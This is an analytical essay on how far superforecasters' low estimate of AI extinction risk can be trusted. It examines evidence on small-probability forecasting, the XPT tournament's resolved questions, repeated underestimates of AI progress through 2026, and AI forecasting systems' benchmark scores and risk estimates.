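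Leading researchers on superforecasting are cautious about very small probabilities. In their reply to Taleb, Tetlock and colleagues write that no one has ever tested whether their methods of selection and training produce teams that can handle such risks. They see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of those methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", though they say nobody knows how quickly. In their own defence, they report Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of competing groups, but these come from questions in the 10% to 90% range. Two of the three authors led the Good Judgment Project, so they had an incentive to claim more if the evidence allowed it.

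Hardly anyone has studied how accurate very low-probability forecasts are, and Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a practical reason. If people forecast a set of events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, probably none will happen, so nobody will learn whether a forecast of 1% or one in a million was closer.

Researchers can test some estimates of small probabilities without a long wait, because they already know how often the events happen. Karger demonstrated this by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The correct figure is around one in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20, and her second was close. One example proves little, but researchers could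 put questions like this to many people.

Pavel Atanasov, a co-author of the paper that preceded the XPT, was leading a larger experiment of this kind. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not yet know whether that would hold up. The Forecasting Research Institute also planned to test top forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023). Such tests could show whether superforecasters handle small numbers better than other people do. They would be less informative about extinction from AI, since deaths from stings are known to happen and have a stable yearly rate.

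### The effect of asking for odds

A question's wording can shift small estimates by far more than the gap between superforecasters and experts. The institute discovered this when it put the XPT's extinction questions to 912 college graduates from the public. Their median answers were a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

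The institute then asked the same group again in a different format. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. Their median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million. Their median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, lower than their earlier estimate by a factor of 600,000.

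Neither set of answers seems to reflect a considered judgement. The second set puts the probability of extinction from any cause at about 1/600 of what both XPT groups gave for extinction from natural causes alone. The low examples also seem to have pulled people's answers down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute later removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Those people may have meant only that the risk was very small, and picked a number that seemed to express that. The experiment also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

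A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, gave a reasonable reply. He or she thought the effect was probably weaker in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed views on the risks, and because superforecasters, who often work with probabilities, should be less easily confused by a switch from percentages to odds. The tournament results partly fit this reply. Superforecasters answered in percentages and still gave figures as low as 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, so the format did not prevent them from using very small numbers.

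But a much weaker effect could still matter. If the switch to odds divided superforecasters' estimates by a factor one-thousandth as large as the public's, 0.38% would become about 1 in 160,000. As of Karger's interview, the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. He acknowledged that the XPT had used the standard approach and had largely not addressed how best to ask about small probabilities.

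Experts' answers also vary more than differences in evidence can easily explain. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal presents a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction in the next five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Taking the median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it does not help if most people attach no clear meaning to such small probabilities.

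The evidence here does not show whether 0.38% is more likely to be too high or too low. A reader who commented on Morris's post suspected that people rarely think about one-in-a-hundred-million events and so give 0.001% when they mean something far smaller, which would make most very low estimates too high. The post also points to a related finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people often ignore unlikely events, but give them too much weight once someone draws their attention to them. XPT participants spent months discussing extinction, so this could also have raised their estimates. However, Kahneman and Tversky mainly studied choices between gambles with stated odds, not probabilities people work out for themselves. The Good Judgment Project data suggest instead that very low estimates tend to be too low, since forecasters as a whole were somewhat overconfident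 when they gave them.

Even if the percentages are too high, 0.38% is still closer to the truth than 3%. The format problem is therefore a reason to distrust the 0.38% figure, but it gives little reason to prefer the experts' 3%.

### Small probabilities built from known parts

Some tiny probabilities are beyond serious doubt even without a forecasting record. In a lottery where players pick six numbers from 49, there are 13,983,816 possible combinations, so a ticket has about a one-in-14-million chance of winning. We can know this without watching millions of draws, because it follows from the number of balls and the fact that each is equally likely to be drawn.

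The same method could in principle connect superforecasters' proven skill to an estimate like 0.38%. Suppose extinction requires three successive steps, each with a 16% chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of all three is about 0.4%. If each step has a 31% chance instead, the result is about 3%. In this example, the two groups disagree about whether each step has a 16% or a 31% chance, and superforecasters have shown skill with probabilities in that range. Tetlock and his co-authors recommended diagrams that break a risk into conditional steps, partly so that forecasters would not jump straight to a tiny number.

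But errors multiply too. If each of the three steps is really five percentage points more likely than the forecaster thinks, the total more than doubles, to about 0.9%. The total also depends on how the forecaster divides up the problem. Tetlock and his co-authors warn that people often give a set of outcomes a lower probability than they give its parts added together, so listing separate routes to extinction tends to raise the total. Another reader of Morris expected a different breakdown to lower it. Reducing humanity to 5,000 people means killing 99.99994% of it, and he guessed that many forecasters had losses of 99% to 99.99% in mind. He thought their figures for extinction would have been much lower if they had estimated each further loss separately.

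Judging by the XPT medians, superforecasters and experts seem to differ fairly little on how likely an AI catastrophe is to end in extinction. They disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2.13% chance and extinction a 0.38% chance, which implies that about 18% of catastrophes would end in extinction. The experts' medians of 12% and 3% imply 25%. Dividing one median by another is a crude way to estimate this share.

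The institute's later survey showed that the disagreement remains even when the arrival of advanced AI is treated as a separate question. The remaining question is how likely such systems would be to cause a catastrophe. The superforecasters still give this a small probability, and unlike the probability of winning the lottery, it can't be calculated from known parts.

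## Whether forecasting skill carries over to AI and to longer horizons

Nobody can calculate the probability of AI extinction, so the 0.38% figure rests on superforecasters' judgement about a new technology over the rest of the century. They earned their title by forecasting other subjects over periods of months. The most direct test of whether their skill carries over comes from the XPT's short-run questions, several of which were about AI progress. Some of those now have answers.

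### The first 38 questions

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 questions that had resolved by then. They covered AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute counts 172 questions in all, presumably because it counts each date on a question separately.

Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could explain the difference.

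Although superforecasters and experts scored so closely, the questions were probably able to separate better forecasters from worse ones. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap as large as the one between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. Both XPT groups evidently had some skill, or put in some effort, that the public did not. But superforecasters showed no more of it than the experts, so the results on these questions do not support the premise that superforecasters have the better record.

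The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

The group result is more relevant here because 0.38% and 3% are also medians. Taking a median cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, such as careless reading or a stray guess, but not a mistake that most of the group shares. On AI, most participants were wrong in the same direction.

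### AI and climate technology

Four of the resolved questions asked how soon AI would reach a certain level on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The groups gave these probabilities to what happened:

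| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more every time. Each ratio measures how strongly the outcome favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters'. Each result alone distinguishes the two groups about as well as 30 to 50 non-events would on questions where one group gives a probability of 0.38% and the other gives 3%.

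The four results are far from independent, because all four depended on how quickly language models would improve after 2022. Multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to one in the experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence. One misjudgement about the pace of improvement could have produced all four misses, in which case they count as a single result that favours the experts by a factor of two to four. That is still evidence against the premise that superforecasters' habits work as well for AI as for politics.

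On climate technology, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than experts, though both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected plants to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The plants captured 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

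In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate where change came quickly and less accurate where it came slowly. This makes it hard to credit the AI experts with special foresight, because a general tendency to expect a lot from one's own field would have given the same results. Two fields are too few to tell whether the AI experts had that tendency or had noticed something real about AI. If their 3% comes from the tendency, it is probably too high. If they had noticed something real, their advantage on the benchmarks is a reason to take the 3% more seriously.

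### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This rules out a strong link but not a moderate one. Even with all 169 participants in the comparison, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 in size to be distinguishable from chance. The scores are also noisy, because each person answered only some of the short-run questions. Suppose a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of −0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as −0.15, and the institute could easily have missed it.

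The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, which makes any effect of skill harder to see. A sample that ranged from very poor forecasters to very good ones might show one. The 38 questions covered at most three years, so someone could be excellent at them without having any special ability to forecast events in the 2080s.

Still, the XPT was the best opportunity so far to find out whether accurate people consider extinction from AI unlikely. A clear negative correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates would have been evidence for 0.38%, and a clear positive one for 3%. The scores so far do not favour either estimate.

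### Why expecting no change scores well

The mechanical rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which also helped people who expected little to change. A proper scoring rule removes that advantage over a long enough series of questions, but 38 questions are too few for that.

Suppose that each of the 38 questions is about an upheaval with a true probability of 5%, and that one forecaster says 5% while another says 1%. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster gains 0.0024 on the first each time an upheaval doesn't happen and loses 0.0776 each time one does. The second forecaster therefore comes out ahead if none of the 38 upheavals happens, and slightly ahead if one does. The chance of no more than one is 43%, so a forecaster whose probabilities are five times too low would beat a perfectly calibrated rival that often.

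The advantage is much larger if the upheavals share a cause. If all 38 depend on a sudden acceleration in AI, they happen together or not at all, and the forecaster who says 1% wins 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, that forecaster does very badly on all 38.

Someone who habitually expects things to stay as they are will also give a low probability to human extinction, which has never happened and would be an extreme change. The habit could therefore produce both a good short-run record and a low extinction estimate without any insight into AI. But if it were the main explanation for people's scores, the most accurate participants should have given the lowest extinction estimates, and they did not. People with this habit may have lost as much accuracy on the AI questions as they gained on the others.

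Assuming no change until there is strong evidence for it is a defensible habit because it is usually right. Most predicted upheavals do not arrive on schedule, as the forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture show, so a forecaster with this habit will avoid many errors that enthusiasts make. The habit reflects knowledge about the world, and a scoring rule should reward it. But it is least useful when a field is changing quickly, and a forecaster's record in slower fields does not indicate when rapid change has begun.

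### Forecasts of AI progress through 2026

Forecasts made since the XPT suggest that its AI misses were not a one-time surprise, even though it ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 330 specialists in AI, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters.

In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score any AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the earlier models had solved three between them.

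The same thing happened more quickly the following spring. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The best result so far was 1.5 hours in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3.1 hours.

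Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, collected more such cases in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but the best score was 94% by September.

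Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He is not a neutral judge, because he chose which forecasts to compare and had argued in 2025 that artificial general intelligence had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. But he also counts his own misses, and his ranking of superforecasters and experts matches the XPT results. The 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* likewise says that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

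The most striking miss concerned the Millennium Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one. They had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

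OpenAI reported that it took about 88 hours to get from launch to solution, according to its account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Checking the proof in the formal language Lean took another 17 hours. By early December, AI-assisted work had solved several of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

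This miss would mean little on its own, but it is more worrying as one of a series of errors that nearly all point the same way. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to break down, though he adds that some experts see no problem. Their view has merit if the misses share a cause, because a forecaster who made one reasonable but mistaken judgement about the pace of progress would be wrong about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics together.

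Todd's explanation of his errors fits this. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last or fall back to the old one, so he often predicted something halfway between. That would have been sensible in most subjects, but the faster trend continued, and he had also given too little weight to further acceleration. He now thinks he misread benchmark scores as well, because at steady progress a score that doubles from 2% to 4% later doubles from 10% to 20%, rather than rising from 10% to 12%.

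The institute's panel had also estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because the question required recognition by the Clay institute, which waits at least two years after publication. Even a solution published in September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028, so his forecast was not a miss, though it looks like one.

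Mayland's forecast was sound, but he based it on the rules, and it would have been just as sound if AI had made no progress. Careful reading is part of what makes superforecasters accurate, and it means they can score well on AI questions without making any judgement about AI. His 2030 forecast did require such a judgement, and he gave 40%, about twice the median of either group. He started from the history of the problems, which had been open for about a century on average with one solved, then moved well away from it because of AI's progress and a statement by the head of Google DeepMind.

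AI experts do not have a consistently good record either. Six years after a survey asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that their overall view of the pace of progress had been "just right". But in December 2024, as Todd notes, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. That was almost three decades too late. On the questions scored so far, experts have been more accurate than superforecasters, but both groups have been wrong.

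Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, by 0.39 points against 0.20 on a ten-point scale. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, their median date for it is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts', so on this measure the gap in expectations about capability has closed. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of AI extinction risk dates from 2022, before these changes.

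### Capability and danger

A defender of the lower estimate can argue that these misses matter little. Winning a mathematics competition is very different from killing nearly everyone, so a forecaster may predict the first too late and still be right about the second. AI's effects on the world have so far been smaller than its test results might suggest. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

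Some superforecasters deliberately distinguish between what AI can do and what it does in the world. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. In late 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. Assuming that this share doubles every year, he expects 2.2% in 2027. The median expert on the panel expects 7.3%. Mayland allows more for regulation and for the work of expanding city by city. If his figure proves closer, it will be some evidence that superforecasters are better at judging what AI does in the world than what it can do.

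The reply is a good one, but the danger from AI depends partly on its capability. In the XPT follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a higher risk of extinction when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* provides a more direct example. In it, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and the generalists gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

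By their own reasoning, the participants' figure for 2028 was too low by a factor of about five, only because they had misjudged what AI could do. They also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. In a different scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if DNA orders were screened and the models had protections. The effect of misjudging AI's capabilities depends on how people respond, and the benchmark questions did not test forecasts of those responses.

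### Forecasts that took decades to score

Even a perfect record on AI in 2026 would not show that forecasters are accurate over longer horizons, because most of the period up to 2100 is further away than any forecasts that have been scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes ten years, so it examines past predictions instead. Many of these are too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy warns that the data needed to score even the precise ones may no longer exist. People who argue about long-range forecasting tend to pick a few famous successes or failures that support their side.

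The study of nuclear proliferation and national borders by Tetlock and colleagues is one of the few that scored forecasts over 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. Among the countries they asked about, 12% of the possible changes in nuclear status and 23% of the possible border changes happened within 25 years.

The proliferation specialists' average Brier score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, while predicting no change would have scored about 0.12 at 25 years. Errors in forecasts about borders grew two and a half times as fast. Tetlock and colleagues extend the curves and project that, soon after the 50-year mark, forecasts about borders will be no better than saying 50% every time. The proliferation specialists would still beat that standard after a century, but it is an easy one for events this uncommon.

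These results are evidence that some people can foresee some things more than a few years ahead. They offer less support for superforecasters' long-range skill, because the forecasts were made long before anyone had identified superforecasters, and the people who knew the subject showed the clearest long-range skill.

Proliferation and borders also differ from AI in how risk builds up. If an event has the same chance f each year, its chance over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so 1% a year becomes 63% in a century. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters roughly followed this formula, though most of those who gave an appreciable risk for the first five years raised it too little for later periods. Estimating the present rate well was therefore a large part of forecasting these subjects.

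Near-term risk is a small part of the estimates for extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters in the XPT put the risk at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. The second figure is nearly 400 times the roughly 0.001% that a constant rate would imply. The experts gave 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100, which is about 15 times what a constant rate would imply. Both groups evidently expected the danger to grow steeply, so most of their disagreement is about how AI and the world will change. Forecasters have misjudged changes in the pace of AI progress since 2022.

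The same study gives a small example of a good record failing to settle a long-range dispute. In 1997, participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. No one used one in either period, so the specialists scored better, with Brier scores of 0.01 against 0.06. But the two groups gave almost the same figures for the next 50 and 100 years, about 30% and 40%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help choose between their long-range forecasts.

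The specialists may not have judged the risk any better. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. On AI, the superforecasters are the less worried group, as the specialists were on nuclear war.

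### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, more than any of the four AI questions above, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09. The result also depends on Bostrom's opinion alone, and he could reasonably decline to affirm it while others consider the matter settled.

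Other questions are closer to AI's effects on the world, such as those about the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These could show whether superforecasters' caution about effects holds up better than their caution about capabilities. The institute also plans to test whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views about extinction, which would be more relevant than the three-year comparison.

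Some of the 2030 questions will not help to choose between the groups. Both predicted about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, so any result will fit their forecasts equally well. Both also gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 such a low probability that its absence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

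## AI forecasters with similar scores and higher risk estimates

If the habits behind a good forecasting score also produce good estimates of AI risk, then forecasters with similar scores should give similar estimates. In the XPT, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their risk estimates, but they had all spent months hearing the same arguments. AI systems offer a second test, because the best of them now forecast ordinary events about as well as superforecasters do. Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has published four leading models' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

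If the models and the superforecasters gave similar estimates, that would mildly support the track-record argument. If their estimates differed widely, good scores would be compatible with both high and low estimates and would give little reason to prefer the low ones. Either result is informative only if the two groups have similar scores and answered the same question.

### ForecastBench and the parity claim

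The scores come from ForecastBench, a test that the institute runs mainly for large language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the questions are about events whose outcomes are not yet known, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. Each round has 250 "dataset" questions and 250 "market" questions. Software generates the dataset questions from published series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The market questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or forecast public events.

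*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 that lead had all but disappeared, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The data therefore do not show a difference in accuracy, though a small one could exist.

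Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgement because many of them concern one-off events. Dataset questions favour a forecaster who can look up a lot of data quickly.

The human data in the comparison are older and more limited, because they come from 39 superforecasters who made forecasts only once, in July 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is sound. The benchmark uses the group's median forecast, which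 recovers only some of the advantage of a team. The objection also matters for the XPT, where superforecasters worked in teams for months.

Whether AI systems match superforecasters also depends on the questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points on Metaculus in the second quarter of 2025. AI systems have improved quickly since then, and by November 2026 Alexander judged that they matched or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest.

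### What copying the market price is worth

On market questions, forecasters can see the market price as it stood ten days before their forecast is due. A system could do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and complains that nobody had checked whether the newer systems also copy the prices.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would earn. ForecastBench grades market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market says 40%, a forecaster says 30% and the event does not happen, the forecaster scores 0.09 against the market's 0.16, for a result of −0.07. A negative result means that the forecaster improved on the market. The institute converts the average into an index on which a perfect forecaster would get 100 and someone who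 always answers 50% would get about 50:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The objection is very strong for most entries. Nearly all of the test models' advantage over always answering 50% came from the market price, and they would have done better by copying it exactly. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market.

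The objection is much weaker against Cassi's system, which scored almost six points more than a copier would. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations, so both sides had the same help. It is less certain that either truly beats the market. Each passes a significance test on its own, but neither passes once Dominus corrects for having run 527 tests. Dominus defends the uncorrected results, arguing that others had already singled out these two. This argument holds for the superforecasters but is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it was top of the leaderboard.

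Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. ForecastBench therefore covers many unlikely events, which the organisers of the IARPA tournaments had tried to avoid. But a forecaster can do well on those questions by repeating the market price, and Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%. Similar scores on this benchmark are therefore mostly evidence of skill at improving on prices in the middle of the range. No market can provide a useful starting price for human extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

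Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters think AI does well where there is plenty of data, as in weather, sport and finance, but struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse. If they are right, equal scores on ForecastBench overstate how well the models would handle a question like extinction, for which there is hardly any data.

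### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard of risk forecasts by AI models, on September 11, 2026. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to *AIRO* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median of the four models' forecasts.

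The AIRO question about AI catastrophe asks for the probability of an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its proximate cause. This is close to the XPT's definition of catastrophe. The institute also put a similar question to the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in May and June 2026. The table combines the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) with those that Hadshar reports from the XPT:

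| Forecasters | Asked in | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts | mid-2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' median risk estimate is 47 times the XPT superforecasters' for 2030, about eight times for 2050 and almost six times for 2100. It is also higher than the LEAP experts' median for every date.

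The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so both of those must be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5 was therefore well below the other three. Its estimate is lower than the LEAP experts' 2% and only about twice the XPT superforecasters' 0.73%. A dashboard that used Opus 5 alone would have shown far less disagreement with the human forecasters.

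The models' higher figures seem to be specific to AI rather than a sign of general pessimism. The models put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, compared with the LEAP experts' 4.2%. Subtracting each group's AI figure leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts, which suggests that their estimates for pandemics, nuclear war and other causes are roughly the same. This comparison is crude because it subtracts one median from another.

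The institute takes the models' forecasts seriously mainly because of the parity result, which it says gives "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may now be state of the art. It describes automated forecasting as a supplement to asking people. The evidence supports about as much as that, because ForecastBench scores questions that resolve fairly soon, while the AIRO forecasts are for 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' long-range estimates have the same problem. The models' practical advantages are clearer, since they can answer hundreds of questions without tiring and revise their answers every week as the news changes.

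### Whether the models' estimates are their own

The AIRO medians are very close to those of the XPT's AI experts, at 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% compared with 0.35%, 5% and 12%. This could be a coincidence, or the models could have reached similar conclusions from similar arguments. But the XPT results have been public since 2023, and the models may have learned them in training or found them in their web searches. If so, the published estimates serve the same role as the market price on ForecastBench, but they aren't backed by thousands of traders with money at stake.

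There is some evidence for this kind of borrowing. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written.

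The two studies also cover quite different outcomes. Kauk's question has no deadline and includes disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, while the AIRO question requires the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by a given date. Yet the models gave about 10% for Kauk's question and 12.3% by 2100 for AIRO's. The similarity proves nothing, because the AIRO models had done research first and Kauk's had not, but it would not be surprising if models simply associate "about 10%" with disaster from AI.

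One of Kauk's results is harder to explain as models repeating their training text. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the bottom of the price range to 13.2% at the top. Expensive models are usually more capable, and probably better forecasters too. If so, better AI forecasters tend to give higher risk estimates, the opposite of what one would expect from the track-record argument. However, price is only a rough guide to capability, and the expensive models may have been trained on different text from the cheap ones.

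AI and human forecasters sometimes give similar estimates for the distant future. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI systems put the chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. This is a single example and the outcome is unknown, but it suggests that a long horizon alone is not enough to make AI and human forecasts differ.

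### How fair the comparison is

The fairest comparison would have superforecasters and AI models answer the same question in the same year. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about AI catastrophe in its mid-2026 survey, but its summary of the results, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives the experts' medians for that question and not the superforecasters'. The summary gives both groups' medians for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70% and the median expert at 62%.

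So superforecasters are no longer less worried than the other group about every kind of harm from AI. But 70% is a mid-range probability, and someone can expect a serious AI accident while thinking AI is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity. Their answer about the smaller disaster is weak evidence of what they now think about the larger one.

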